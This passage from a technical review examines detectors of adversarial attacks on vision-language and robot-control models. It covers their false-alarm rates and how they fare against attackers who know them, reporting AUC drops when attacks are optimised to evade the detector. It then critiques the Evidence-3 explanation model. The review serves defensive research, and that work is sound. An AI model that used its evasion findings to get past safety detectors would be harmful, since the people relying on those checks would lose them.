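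When the attack targeted the image encoder instead, PIP detected every attacked image but raised false alarms on 10% of normal ones. With ten normal images for each attacked one, half of all alarms were false. Zhang and colleagues attribute the false alarms to the difference between the training and test attacks. That can't be the whole explanation, because false alarms come from normal images, and their rate shouldn't depend on the attack if the classifier and the kind of photographs stay the same. Something else about the two tests probably differed. Asking three irrelevant questions and taking the majority result reduced the false alarm rate to 1.2%.

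PIP also detects attacks less reliably when they are weaker than those it was trained on, which changed each pixel by up to 8/255. It caught 82.8% of attacks limited to 4/255 and 38.2% of those limited to 2/255.

Of the three methods, the response profile has the best evidence of transfer between attacks. GeoDetect is faster, and its nearest-neighbour version takes about 6 milliseconds per image. PIP needs a model that can answer questions, and its classifier has to be retrained for each model. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues report better results than PIP, but the three groups used different models and attacks, so their main results can't be used to rank the methods.

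### Detectors built for robots

Two other groups built detectors for VLAs. In *Detect and Suppress*, Horiba, Aoki and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on the internal numbers of π0.5 while an adversarial patch appeared and disappeared during simulated tasks. The classifier caught the patch in 82% to 85% of the frames that contained it and raised false alarms on 0.4% to 0.7% of the others, the lowest false-alarm rates for any robot model covered here. However, the researchers generated only one patch per model and left unseen attacks to future work, so the classifier may have learned to recognise that one patch.

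Detecting the patch also did little to restore the robot's performance. π0.5 succeeded 54.4% of the time without an attack and 26.0% of the time when the patch appeared ten times in a run. Suppressing the part of the model's internal response most associated with the patch whenever the classifier raised an alarm increased the success rate to 32.4%.

The other detector checks the camera image against the robot's joint sensors, which show where its arm is regardless of what the camera records. Wang, Xu and Li (2026), in *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency*, use the joint angles, the arm's known shape and the camera's calibration to calculate which part of the image the arm should occupy. They then use Mahalanobis distances to find which parts of the image the model represents as robot and which as background. Some patches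 make the model respond as if there were a second arm at the patch's position, and others weaken its response to the real arm. Both create a mismatch between where the arm should appear and where the model represents it, and the detector flags large mismatches.

This works without any examples of attacks. However, a camera knocked out of position would probably cause the same mismatch. An edit that only made green tomatoes look red might cause none, because the arm would still appear in the right place.

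### Attackers who know the detector

Detectors have often failed against attackers who know how they work. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, got past all ten detectors they examined. Only some of the 2026 papers test against such attackers. Vashagh and Razavi-Far's experiments and those on GeoDetect include attackers who try to fool the model while keeping the detector's score low. Zhong's and Horiba's groups don't test this, and neither did Zhang's in 2024. The table shows AUC in percent.

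| Detector and test | Attacker ignores the detector | Attacker tries to evade it |
|---|---|---|
| Response profile, CIFAR-10 | 99.5 | 79.3 |
| Response profile, STL-10 | 98.6 | 83.8 |
| GeoDetect, nearest neighbours, CLIP (CNN) | 99.99 | 67.8 |
| GeoDetect, nearest neighbours, ALBEF | 99.8 | 51.4 |
| GeoDetect, local dimensionality, CLIP (CNN) | 98.5 | 83.8 |
| GeoDetect, local dimensionality, CLIP (ViT) | 99.4 | 31.6 |

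The response-profile figures are averages over PGD, CW and Flow from two separate experiments, so the size of the drop is approximate. The GeoDetect figures come from Flickr30k, a collection of photographs. Local dimensionality, another of its scores, measures how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance. An AUC of 31.6% means the detector usually rated attacked images as more normal than the normal ones.

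Hasanebrahimi and colleagues' claim that their method is robust to informed attackers is hard to accept for the nearest-neighbour score, which fell to the level of guessing on ALBEF. The local-dimensionality score did better on a second photograph collection, COCO, where it stayed between 84% and 95%. But in some tests with ALBEF and TCL, a similar model, attacks designed to evade this score were easier to detect than attacks that weren't, which suggests that the search for evasive attacks was not very good and that a more skilful attacker might do better.

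Vashagh and Razavi-Far used the same evasion test on four geometric scores like those in GeoDetect. The best of them averaged 69.3% on CIFAR-10 and 75.2% on STL-10, about 9 to 10 points below the response profile. With a score of 79.3%, the response profile still rates a normal image as more suspicious than an attacked one about a fifth of the time.

The joint-sensor detector may be harder to evade. Its designers tried attacks that preserved the model's view of the arm and others that directly minimised the mismatch, and they report that both did less harm to the robot's performance. This makes sense if the patches work mainly by disrupting the model's estimate of the arm's position.

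### What a detector's output can support in words

An alarm from an attack detector does not show that there was an attack. *Deep Detector Health Management under Adversarial Campaigns* (2019) argues that such detectors respond to difficult images. They appear to recognise attacks because every successful attack produces a difficult image and few ordinary photographs are difficult. The usual definition of an adversarial example also includes intent to deceive, which is not a property of the pixels.

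Experiments with corruptions support this. A detector in *Detecting and Diagnosing Adversarial Images with Class-Conditional Capsule Reconstructions* (2019) also flagged almost all of a set of corrupted handwritten digits that people can still read. In *Adversarial Detection and Correction by Matching Prediction Distributions* (2020), a detector's score rose for images in which noise, blur or brightness changes had harmed the classifier's performance. The paper presents this as an advantage, and it may well be one for a robot, since fog that makes its arm miss also deserves a warning, though one that doesn't mention an attacker.

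In *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026), Vashagh and Razavi-Far report a detector that does distinguish attacks from ordinary image changes, with 96.4% accuracy in a test that included Gaussian noise. Glare and fog change an image very differently from Gaussian noise, so the result may not carry over to them. The paper leaves real-world image changes to future work.

A colour distance of 3.2 supports the sentence "The colours in this image are unusual for this camera", and the average hue used to calculate it supports "The picture is more yellow than usual". Neither number is enough to attribute the change to coloured light, let alone to an attack. A high share of fine detail supports "The image has more fine detail than usual, possibly noise".

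Detectors that use a model's responses are better at finding optimised attacks but provide less information for an explanation. Few people could work out what changed in a picture from an odd pattern of similarity to 70 prompts. An alarm based on a response profile supports, at most, the statement "The vision model responds to this image in an unusual way". PIP missed most of the weakest attacks, so the absence of an alarm justifies saying "No known problem detected" but not "The image is unaltered".

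Kim's group describes its randomly drawn tints and noise as adversarial attacks. If the group's training explanations do the same, the model will have learned to report an attack when its only evidence is unusual colour statistics. To justify the word "attack", a robot would need other evidence, such as a mismatch between the image and a copy saved on the camera.

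## Evidence-3: a robot model trained to explain altered images

Kim and colleagues, at Gyeongsang National University in South Korea, presented Evidence-3 in a two-page poster at a mobile-security conference in Sapporo in December 2025. Evidence-3 is their name for the part that detects and explains alterations. They added it to OpenVLA-OFT so that one model produces both the robot's movements and a written explanation. The group may have done checks that it didn't have room to report in two pages. The poster names no code repository, and no code release or follow-up study seems to have appeared since, so outsiders can't run the model to check it themselves.

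### Making the training data

The images come from a simulated Franka Emika Panda, a common research arm, and a single colour camera in Isaac Sim, Nvidia's robot simulator. Software then alters each image x:

x′ = T_S(x), where S ⊆ {hue shift, illumination change, noise}

S is a random subset of the three changes (hue shift, different illumination and noise), so there are eight possible subsets, including one with no changes. If the software picks each subset equally often, each change appears in half of the images, and one in eight images is unaltered. Kim and colleagues don't give the actual proportions or the strength of the changes. They also don't confirm that some images stay unaltered, and without such images in training, a model can't learn to report that nothing is wrong.

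A program then calculates the colour distance, the share of fine detail and the unevenness of detail, and adds all three to the robot's instruction. A made-up example is "Pick up the red block. Colour distance 3.2, fine detail 20%, entropy deviation 0.25." The real system may use words such as "high" instead of numbers.

The three statistics don't match the three alterations one to one. A hue shift and a large change in brightness both raise the colour distance, and no statistic is specific to lighting. The distance also has no direction, so a value of 3.2 can mean the picture is too red or too green. To correct for a tint, the model would have to get the direction from the image itself.

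### Two outputs from one model

Kim, Finn and Liang (2025) built OpenVLA-OFT to move a robot, not to write text. Their paper, *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models*, describes how they adapted it from OpenVLA. The original model produces the seven numbers of an action one after another, and each can depend only on those before it, much as a chatbot writes a sentence. OpenVLA-OFT predicts all the numbers for several actions at once. In the LIBERO simulations, it predicts eight actions and carries out all of them before using a new image. It can predict the numbers together because it uses bidirectional attention, in which every position in the sequence has access to every other. The designers also removed the layer that turns Llama 2's internal values into words and added a small network, the action head, that turns them into movement values.

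Kim's group needs the model to produce words as well as movements, so the group must have kept or restored the word layer. The poster doesn't explain how the model combines word-by-word writing with bidirectional attention.

Generating a written explanation is also slow. The original OpenVLA took 0.24 seconds to produce the seven tokens of one action on a data-centre graphics card. At that rate, a 40-token explanation would take about 1.4 seconds. OpenVLA-OFT produces eight actions in about 0.07 seconds, so unless the arm waits, it will already have moved by the time the explanation appears.

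Training minimises the sum of two errors:

L_total = 0.5 × L_xai + L_act

L_act is the L1 loss, the average absolute difference between the predicted movement values and those in the demonstration. If the demonstration has a value of 0.30 and the model predicts 0.36, the error is 0.06. L_xai is the cross-entropy of the explanation, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model assigned to the correct next token. The loss for a token is 0.105 if p is 0.9 and 0.693 if p is 0.5. If p is 0.9 for every token and the average movement error is 0.06, the total loss is 0.5 × 0.105 + 0.06, or about 0.113.

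No term in this formula compares the explanation with the movement. The first term rewards agreement between the explanation and a reference text, and the second rewards agreement between the movement and a demonstration. A model that repeats a reference text's claim that a hue shift won't affect the task can therefore get a full score on the first term even if the hue shift makes the arm miss.

The reference texts' claims about effects are probably generic. To find out how an alteration affected a particular movement, the group would have had to run the model on both x and x′, and it reports no such comparison.

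### How much the action errors fell

Kim and colleagues compare three versions of OpenVLA-OFT. "Default" is the baseline, "augmented" also trains on altered images, and "proposed" adds the statistics and explanations. The current action is the first in the predicted sequence, and the next actions are the rest.

| Measure | Default | Augmented | Proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error, current action | 0.0826 | 0.0695 | 0.0647 |
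| Average error, next actions | 0.0788 | 0.0697 | 0.0643 |
| Share of explanation tokens correct | – | – | 99.77% |

The abstract reports that the proposed model improves on the default by 21.7% for the current action and 18.4% for the next ones. Most of that improvement comes from training on altered images. This augmentation alone accounts for 0.0131 of the 0.0179 reduction in error for the current action (about 73%) and 0.0091 of the 0.0145 reduction for the next actions (about 63%). The fair measure of what Evidence-3 itself adds is the comparison with the augmented model, where the errors fell by 6.9% and 7.8%. The group deserves credit for including that model, because many readers would otherwise have attributed the whole improvement to the explanations.

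These differences are small in physical terms. OpenVLA-OFT's standard recipe scales movement values to between −1 and +1. If the group kept that scale, and if a value of 1 meant 5 cm, the average errors for the current action would be 4.1 mm for the default model, 3.5 mm for the augmented one and 3.2 mm for the proposed one. Kim, Finn and Liang trained their own models until the error on training data fell below 0.01, less than a sixth of the proposed model's figure. The two numbers aren't directly comparable, though, since it's unclear from the poster whether its figures come from images kept out of training.

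The improvement over the augmented model could also be partly luck. In *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, Cowling (2026) trained several kinds of robot model repeatedly on the same demonstrations, changing only the random starting point. The error on new demonstrations varied by 4% to 7% between runs of ACT, a small model trained from scratch, and by about 1% between runs of SmolVLA, which starts from a pre-trained model. OpenVLA-OFT is also pre-trained, so its variation may be closer to 1%, in which case the improvement is probably real. But Kim's group reports only one figure for each version. Training each version five times would show whether the improvement is real.

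### Whether learning to explain improves movement

The poster concludes that learning robustness and explanation together improves the prediction of actions. The proposed model differs from the augmented one in two ways, however. It gets the statistics in its instruction, and it learns to write explanations. Either could have caused the improvement, and two more versions of the model would separate them:

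| Statistics in the instruction | Explanation loss | Current action, L1 |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.0695 |
| Yes | No | Not reported |
| No | Yes | Not reported |
| Yes | Yes | 0.0647 |

If the version with statistics alone reached about 0.065, the explanations would have contributed nothing to the movement.

Chen, Belkhale and colleagues (2025), in *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning*, made similar comparisons with a different kind of text. They trained MiniVLA, a robot model with a billion parameters, on descriptions of plans, object positions and upcoming movements, and tested it on 90 simulated tasks. Learning the descriptions before the actions improved performance by 5.4%. Learning both together, which is closest to Evidence-3's explanation loss, improved it by only 1.9%. Including the descriptions in the model's input during training, without asking it to produce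 them, improved it by 2.9%. This resembles including statistics in Evidence-3's instruction, except that Chen's group removed the descriptions at test time.

Training the model to write a description and then an action in one sequence, with the description sometimes left out, worked better than either part alone. The model succeeded on 89.4% of the standard tests without writing any descriptions during them. A model that always wrote its description first reached 90.8%, but was about three times slower. Empty filler tokens lowered performance by 3.8%, so a longer input is unlikely to explain Evidence-3's improvement.

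Chen and colleagues suspect that simultaneous training helps so little because the model learns to write and to act with largely separate parameters. The same could happen in Evidence-3, whose two outputs run in parallel. The content of the text also matters, because knowing where a carrot is helps a robot pick it up, but knowing that the image has a hue shift helps only if the model can compensate for it. The model might learn to compensate, but these experiments don't test that.

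OpenVLA-OFT's movements also may not respond much to the instruction. On a real two-armed robot, Kim, Finn and Liang had to feed the instruction directly into the vision encoder. Without this, the robot reached for the right one of three items only 33% of the time, which is no better than chance. The problem didn't appear in their simulated tasks, but *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) also describes OpenVLA-OFT as relying more strongly on visual cues. The statistics might therefore change Evidence-3's words but barely affect its movements, which is another reason to test it with false statistics and an unchanged image.

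### What the errors leave out about success

A robot that predicts a demonstrator's movements more accurately won't necessarily complete more tasks. When the robot acts, each movement changes what the camera records next, so small errors can build up. Cowling compared prediction errors with the results of 930 attempts by a real arm to pick up a green ball and drop it in a basket. Within each type of model, those with lower errors tended to succeed more often, but error predicted success no better than the number of training demonstrations did.

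Across model types, the ranking by error was almost the reverse of the ranking by success. The model with the lowest error succeeded in 3 of 110 attempts, and in 96% of its attempts the arm never left its resting position. Tests on recorded demonstrations can't detect this fault because the demonstrator always moved. The reversal comes partly from scoring the models over different numbers of future steps. When Cowling counted only the attempts in which SmolVLA's arm started moving, a lower error predicted success well, with a rank correlation of −0.81 (−1 would be perfect).

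Other evidence is mixed on whether lower prediction error goes with more success. *From Teleoperation to Long-Horizon Dexterity* (2026) reports almost no correlation (0.08) between the best loss on held-out data and success at an insertion task. *The Great March 100* (2026) reports that lower prediction errors went with more success for three models on a real robot. A 7% fall in prediction error is therefore encouraging, but it could go with many more completed tasks or no increase.

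Kim's group could test this in the simulator it already uses by running all three versions on the same tasks, with normal and altered images, and counting how often each one succeeds. The poster lists further validation in simulation as future work. Task success is a common measure in this field. For example, *On Robustness of Vision-Language-Action Model against Multi-Modal Perturbations* (2025) reports it for a real arm under four kinds of alteration.

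### What 99.77% token accuracy means

Token accuracy gives every word piece the same weight, although most of them may carry no information about the image. Suppose that an explanation has 40 tokens, of which 37 are the same in every message and three name the alteration. Kim and colleagues don't report such a breakdown, so these numbers are only an illustration. A model that had memorised the 37 fixed tokens and got the other three right half of the time would score

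(37 + 3 × 0.5) / 40 = 96.25%

This model would be useless for identifying alterations, yet its score would look excellent.

A score of 99.77% is clearly better than that. It means an average of 0.0023 × 40 = 0.092 errors per message, or about one error in every 11 messages. If all of these errors fall on the three tokens that matter, each of those tokens is correct 1 − 0.092/3 = 96.9% of the time. The share of messages that misname something would then range from about 3%, if the errors occur together in the same messages, to about 9%, if each occurs in a different message.

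How to interpret the result depends heavily on the length of the message. If the message has 100 tokens and only one names the alteration, the model could score 99.77% while getting that token right just 77% of the time. The group could remove this uncertainty without new training by listing which alterations the model named for each of the eight subsets of changes.

The way the group measured accuracy may also have raised the score. Developers usually train text models by teacher forcing, in which the model gets the correct earlier words at each position and predicts only the next one. Suppose the reference text is "hue shift caused by coloured light" and the model predicts "noise" as the first word. With teacher forcing, it then gets "hue" anyway and can easily complete the phrase, so only one token is wrong. In use, the model has to continue from "noise", and the whole message may be wrong.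 The group doesn't state in the poster which method it used, but teacher forcing is likely, because if the model had written freely, a single extra word would have moved all the later ones out of position and lowered the score sharply.

More seriously, if the group left bidirectional attention on for the text and also fed in the reference explanation, the model had access to the words it was supposed to predict, and a near-perfect score would only mean that it could copy them. Nothing in the poster suggests that this happened. Having the model write without reference text and checking which alterations it names would rule this out and also remove the effect of teacher forcing.

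The high score suggests that the reference texts follow a template. People can describe the same tint in many ways, so no model could predict 99.77% of the words in freely written descriptions. A template is fine for users, who may even prefer familiar sentences, but a program with three yes-or-no outputs and a few stock phrases could produce the same messages without a 7-billion-parameter language model.

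The model may also be restating the three statistics in its instruction. One could test this by training a small classifier on those statistics alone. If the classifier named the alterations as accurately as Evidence-3, the language model would be adding only the wording. The classifier might do worse, because the statistics don't separate a hue shift from a change in brightness well. If Evidence-3 reliably tells those two apart, it must be using the image as well.

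The 99.77% result is good evidence that the model learned to reproduce its training explanations. It isn't enough to call the model's explanations reliable, because nobody has published how often it names the right alteration when it writes on its own.

### Alterations and conditions still to be tested

The group used random alterations, which are usually much less harmful than optimised ones. Watanabe and colleagues found that, on one set of simulated tasks, SmolVLA succeeded 81.2% of the time under normal light, 15.4% under randomly chosen spotlights and 0.0% under an optimised one.

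Training on random image changes can still help. A version of SmolVLA trained on random changes in colour, brightness and sharpness succeeded 78.8% of the time under the optimised spotlight. Evidence-3's training might protect it against some lighting attacks in the same way. Testing this would mean optimising both a spotlight and small pixel changes against the finished model, then recording its movements and explanations. The pixel changes are the harder case because the three statistics can miss them.

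Training on hue shifts could also make a tomato picker useless for judging ripeness, because the version of SmolVLA that learned to cope with the spotlight this way could hardly tell a red ball from a blue one. Watanabe's group avoided the problem by varying saturation, brightness, contrast and sharpness but never hue. With this training, the real arm succeeded in 95.0% of the colour-dependent trials under ordinary light and in 88.8% under the coloured spotlight. Without it, the arm succeeded in 78.8% under ordinary light. Kim and colleagues could check for colour blindness by asking their robot to choose between ripe and unripe fruit in unaltered images.

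They report no false-alarm rate either. Measuring it requires only unaltered images, ideally from scenes and times of day that were not in the training data. If the robot checked one image per second, a 1% false-alarm rate would produce 36 false warnings an hour. No false alarms in 1,000 independent images would show with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.3%.

The training data doesn't include blur, fog, a smeared lens or a sticker. If the reference texts name only hue, illumination and noise, the model will probably describe fog as one of those three, or not mention it. The group could test this by training a version without noisy images and reading its explanations of them. The best explanation would be that the image is unusual in a way the model can't identify, but the model can learn this only if some training texts contain it.

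All the images come from a simulator, and a real coloured lamp changes a picture in more ways than a software hue shift does. Kim and colleagues name real farms as the next step. A first test could put one robot arm in a greenhouse and alter its images with a coloured lamp, a wrong white-balance setting or a dirty lens, since a person would know the true cause each time.

Nobody has tested the explanations on users either. An experiment could give greenhouse workers a plain alarm, a correct explanation or a wrong one, and count how often they fix the right thing. The group with wrong explanations matters most, because it would show whether workers notice the mistake or act on it, for example by replacing a working lamp.

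## Other methods of describing an image change in words

Evidence-3 generates its explanations from one altered image and three statistics. Other systems start from different inputs, such as a list of an object's features, a text record of a road scene or a pair of pictures. The input limits what an explanation can accurately describe. For example, a model that receives only a text record can't describe the colours in the camera image. None of the systems below controls a robot arm, so they can show how well a program describes a change but not how the change affects the arm's movement.

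### Features that change along with the mistake

*Understanding Misclassifications by Attributes* (Gulshad, Akata and colleagues, 2019) uses attributes to explain why an attacked image gets the wrong name. Attributes are features like those people often cite when they name a bird, such as the blue head and red belly of a painted bunting.

They worked with collections of photographs in which every class has a score for each attribute. One collection covers 200 bird species with 312 attributes each. An image network reduces a photograph x to a list of numbers, θ(x), and a trained matrix W turns that list into attribute scores:

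A = θ(x)W

A simple classifier then picks the class whose listed scores are closest to A. To explain a mistake, the method compares the scores for the original and attacked photographs and selects the attributes that changed most. A separate object detector draws a box around any of these it finds in the photograph.

In one example, the attributes of a painted bunting changed from "red belly" and "blue head" to "white belly" and "white head", and the classifier's answer changed to herring gull. An earlier paper, *Interpreting Adversarial Examples with Attributes* (Gulshad, Metzen and colleagues, 2019), also lists a black bill for the bunting and a yellow one for the gull. Heat maps of the pixels that mattered most to the classifier were less helpful. For another bird, they looked much the same before and after the attack.

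"White belly" is false, because anyone looking at the attacked photograph still sees a red one. It does reflect a change inside the network, whose internal numbers now resemble those for a gull. But it doesn't fully explain the mistake, because the attack targeted an ordinary classifier that doesn't use attributes. The weakest attack cut that classifier's accuracy on birds from 81% to 31%, while the attribute-based classifier fell from 76.9% to about 57%. So for at least a quarter of the photographs, the attributes can't explain the ordinary classifier's mistake, because they still indicated the right species.

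The detector's failures may be more useful than the attributes themselves. It could find features that both species share, such as a long tail, but not those that belong only to the wrong species. A robot could treat such a mismatch between words and image as a warning. Gulshad and colleagues give examples of these mismatches but do not count them, and the detector covers only 400 attributes, so it may miss a feature that is not among them. They also left the attribute predictor and the detector out of the attack. An attacker who targeted all three models might make their outputs consistent with the gull.

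### Reasoning about a road scene from text

Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2025), in *WIP* (short for "work in progress"), gave language models a road scene as a structured text record listing the road type, the car's speed, lane markings, signs, other traffic controls, time of day and weather, with a one-sentence description. One record describes a car travelling at 65 mph on a sunny highway with a stop sign. The model has to classify the scene as consistent or showing signs of an attack, and explain why in three to five sentences. In the example on their slides, Gemini 1.5 Flash correctly responds that stop signs belong at intersections or hazards, not on roads built for high speeds. The method is intended for examining a car's logs after the event.

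The AutoSec-X test set has 40 scenarios, which OpenAI's o1 model wrote from 12 sections of the *Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices*, the US standard for road signs. Half of the scenarios break a rule in the manual, and the rest comply with it. A person wrote a reference explanation for each scenario. The table shows accuracy as a number of scenarios, converted from the published figures. The similarity score comes from SBERT, a program that compares the meaning of two texts and gives identical texts a score of 1.

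| Model | Correct verdicts out of 40 | Similarity to reference explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 37 | 0.68 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 35 | 0.69 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (experimental) | 35 | 0.68 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | 35 | 0.67 |
| Llama 3.2 8B | 33 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 33 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 33 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 22 | 0.62 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 20 | 0.53 |

The smallest Llama model did barely better than guessing, but its explanations were much closer to the reference explanations than those of the Qwen models, which got 11 more scenarios right. An explanation can evidently resemble a correct one and still support the wrong verdict. Within the Llama family, the smallest model also had the highest similarity score, which doesn't fit the Fernandez group's interpretation of higher similarity as deeper understanding in larger models.

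In the abstract published with the conference record, Fernandez and colleagues claim that the method distinguishes harmless sensor errors from manipulation and uses the manual as a knowledge base. The experiment doesn't test the first claim, because the 20 harmless scenarios contain correctly placed signs rather than sensor errors. The second claim is only partly true. The o1 model received the manual's sections when it wrote the scenarios, but the prompt for the tested models just describes them as experts on traffic rules, so the experiment measures their recall of where signs belong.

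Some of the descriptions may also reveal the answer. In the rule-breaking half, one driver "unexpectedly" sees a left-turn sign, and an expressway has an "unexpected" pedestrian crossing sign. In the other half, one speed limit "matches the road's geometry". If the tested models received the same wording, they could have answered these correctly without knowing the rule.

A more basic limit is that the language model never receives the pixels. Suppose someone repaints a school-zone sign from 25 to 45 mph, an example the researchers use. The model can correctly flag 45 mph as too fast near a school. But the record would be the same if the car's software had misread an untouched sign or if someone had edited the video, so the model's explanation of the cause can only be a guess. The model would also miss any change that leaves the record plausible, such as a sticker that completely hides a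 stop sign.

The method still has an advantage over pixel statistics, because a well-made false sign can look completely normal, and only knowledge of roads reveals that it is in the wrong place. Giving the model the pixels as well exposes its descriptions to visual attacks. *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues, 2026) reports simulations in which adversarial patches on roadside advertisements also distorted the scene descriptions of three driving models that use camera images.

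### Naming distortions from a single picture

Image-quality researchers have long scored pictures. *Depicting Beyond Scores* (2023) introduced DepictQA, a model that describes a picture's distortions in words and compares them between pictures. Its training data included undistorted reference images, though the paper also extends the method to pictures without a reference.

*From Glance to Scrutiny* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) presents the newest such system, GS-IQA, which needs no reference image. GS-IQA draws a box around each damaged region, names one of 12 distortion types and rates its severity from 1 to 5. The researchers trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries several answers and gets a reward for the better ones. The model gets a reward for its severity rating only if it has found the right region and named the right type, because a rating of the wrong region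 means little.

In the table, F1 is a combined measure of missed regions and false ones, with 1 as a perfect score.

| Model | Finding regions, F1 | Type correct, % | Severity correct, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| GS-IQA | 0.93 | 94.7 | 73.2 |
| Same model before training | 0.27 | 93.1 | 31.6 |
| Version trained on reference answers | 0.86 | 46.7 | 58.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.63 | 60.3 | 56.3 |
| GPT-5 | 0.18 | 67.7 | 40.0 |

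The type scores probably cover only the regions that a model located correctly. That would explain how the untrained model scored 93.1% even though it found fewer than a fifth of the regions. Training therefore mainly taught GS-IQA to find damage and judge its severity.

The version trained on reference answers found most of the regions but named the wrong type more than half the time. It is the closest to Evidence-3, which also learns by reproducing reference texts. Kim's group could instead try rewarding its model for each alteration it names correctly, regardless of wording.

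GS-IQA does worse on unfamiliar image collections. On four of them, it named the type of distortion correctly 66% to 83% of the time and the severity 35% to 53% of the time. It also has no category for a hue shift; the nearest are too much and too little saturation. Its training data includes undistorted pictures, for which the right answer is "None", so it can learn to report that nothing is wrong. The main results don't include a separate false-alarm rate for those pictures.

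General-purpose models can name a wider range of distortions, but not very reliably. In *DistortBench*, Goyal, Eppa and Bannihatti Kumar (2026) applied 27 distortions, including a colour shift, to 100 photographs at five levels of severity. They asked 18 VLMs to pick the right combination of type and severity from four options, without a reference image. Qwen3.5 27B was the best model, with 61.9%, and GPT-5.4 scored 51.6%. A majority vote of three people with imaging experience scored 65.7%. On colour distortions alone, Qwen3.5 27B scored 58.3% and GPT-5.4 scored 50.0%.

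Mild distortions were especially hard for GPT-5.4, which got 38.4% of the mildest cases right and 72.9% of the strongest. In four out of five comparisons, the version of a model that reasoned before answering did worse than the one that answered directly.

These scores may underestimate how often the models recognise the type. People, at least, found severity harder, naming the right type 83.6% of the time on average and the right severity level 69.9%.

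However, the answer options contain a clue. One wrong option always has the correct type but a different level, and another has the correct level but a different type. In the paper's example, the options are Gaussian blur at level 1, lens blur at level 3, Gaussian blur at level 3 and JPEG compression at level 5. Only "Gaussian blur" and "level 3" appear twice, so a reader can find the answer without the picture. The models don't exploit this consistently, or they would score far higher. Running the test without the images would show whether the clue helps them.

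Every picture in the test is distorted, so it can't show how often a model would report a problem in a normal one.

### Describing the difference between two pictures

*MinCU* (2026) defines image difference captioning as describing the differences in meaning between two similar images. A program using this method compares the images instead of judging what looks normal. It always needs a second image, which for a robot could be an earlier frame.

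Most of this work describes changes in objects rather than in image quality. Spot-the-Diff, an early data set, uses pairs of frames from surveillance cameras, and CLEVR-Change uses computer-generated scenes in which objects change in five ways. A model trained on such pairs would probably describe a hue shift in the image as a change in the objects, such as "the tomatoes have turned orange".

*Panoptic Pairwise Distortion Graph* (2026) compares the distortions in a pair of images region by region. The open models it examines can handle only the whole image or one region at a time, while the closed models can cover all the regions in a pair at once.

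A common way to score these descriptions is to count the words they share with a reference text. *VDiff-Bench* (2026) argues that this can fail to detect missing, reversed or unsupported claims. For example, if the reference is "The second image is redder than the first" and the model writes "The first image is redder than the second", a measure that counts single words gives the model a perfect score, because both sentences contain the same words. Evidence-3's token accuracy has a similar weakness.

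Questions with definite answers avoid much of this problem. *VLM-SubtleBench* (2026) has 13,000 such questions about subtle differences between pictures, along with human-written descriptions for 1,200 pairs.

### Explaining why a picture is fake

A picture from an image generator has no unaltered original, so it isn't an altered image in the sense used for robots. But with a program's explanation of why a picture is fake, as with a robot's message, we can ask whether the reader can check the written evidence against the image.

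In *Towards Explainable Fake Image Detection with Multi-Modal Large Language Models*, Ji, Zhan and colleagues (2025) collected 1,000 real and 1,000 generated pictures and asked GPT-4o and three other models which were generated. Each of six prompts directed the model to different evidence, such as general defects, a close-up of the main object, or violations of common sense. The model then combined its six answers into one verdict with reasons.

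This raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 85.2% with a plain question to 93.4%. The best of 24 volunteers reached 86.3%, and CNNSpot, a trained detector that gives no reasons, reached 91.8%. These figures measure how often the verdicts were correct. Ji's group shows examples of the reasons but doesn't measure how many are true.

A convincing list of reasons is not enough to show that a verdict is right. GPT-4o reached different verdicts with different prompts for 22.3% of the pictures. Because it was instructed to give reasons each time, it argued both that a picture was real and that the same picture was generated. Some of its observations may have been true even when the verdict was wrong, since real skin can look smooth too. Combining the full answers improved accuracy by less than one percentage point over a simple majority vote, which ignores the reasons and was correct 92.5% of the time.

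The prompts also contain hints about what to find. The common-sense prompt mentions finger counts, merged textures and unnaturally bent fences, so a model might report these because it has just read about them.

How easily a reader can check a reason depends on its wording. If the reason is that a hand has too many fingers, anyone can count them. In one published example, GPT-4o's reasons for calling a picture fake include unnatural shadows and poor integration with the background. A reader could compare the shadows with the direction of the light, but there is no obvious test for "poor integration".

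GS-IQA's boxes make its claims easier to check because they show the reader where to look, but the boxes may not always be accurate. *Visual Distortion Detection in UGC Images Using Large Multimodal Models* (2026) warns that models that write locations as text may be too imprecise for this kind of task. GS-IQA's high score suggests that training can largely fix this imprecision, at least on its own test set, where roughly 60% of the pictures have artificial distortions.

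### What each method could say about the greenhouse

Suppose a hue shift makes an unripe tomato look orange in the robot's camera image. The made-up sentences in the table show which details each method could get right and which would have to be guesses.

| Method | Input | Could correctly state | Would have to guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes | Current image | "This fruit looks orange" | Whether the fruit or the image changed |
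| Reasoning over a text record | Another program's description of the scene | "Ripe fruit is unusual this early in the year" | Whether the image has a tint |
| Distortion naming | Current image | "The colours may have shifted" | The fruit's normal colour |
| Difference captioning | Current and earlier images | "The fruit looks more orange than a minute ago" | Why it looks different |
| Fake-image explanation | Current image | "The colours look unusual" | Whether someone edited the image |

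The detector that contradicted "white belly" wouldn't catch the hue shift. The attack on the bunting left its red belly visible, but the hue shift makes the tomato orange in the image, so the detector's output would match the attribute. The text record could reveal a problem only if it included the date or earlier observations of the same plants. The fake-image system can answer only "real" or "generated", and neither describes a real photograph with the wrong colours.

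Difference captioning best supports the stated change. It would also be fairly simple to add to Evidence-3, which could take an earlier frame as a second input. That frame would show the direction of the hue shift, which the colour distance in Evidence-3's instruction can't.

No method in the table could show whether a coloured lamp, a white-balance fault or an edited video feed caused the shift. The attributes come closest to describing the shift's effect, if they are produced by the same network that moves the arm. If that network's score for "orange" rises, the arm may be more likely to pick the tomato, but confirming this requires comparing the arm's movements with and without the hue shift.

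## Whether vision-language models notice degraded images and say so

The image-quality models in the last section describe distortions because someone asks them to. A robot usually gets a task, such as picking a tomato, and nobody asks it whether the picture looks right. To warn its user about fog, it must therefore mention the fog unprompted, which is different from being able to identify it when asked.

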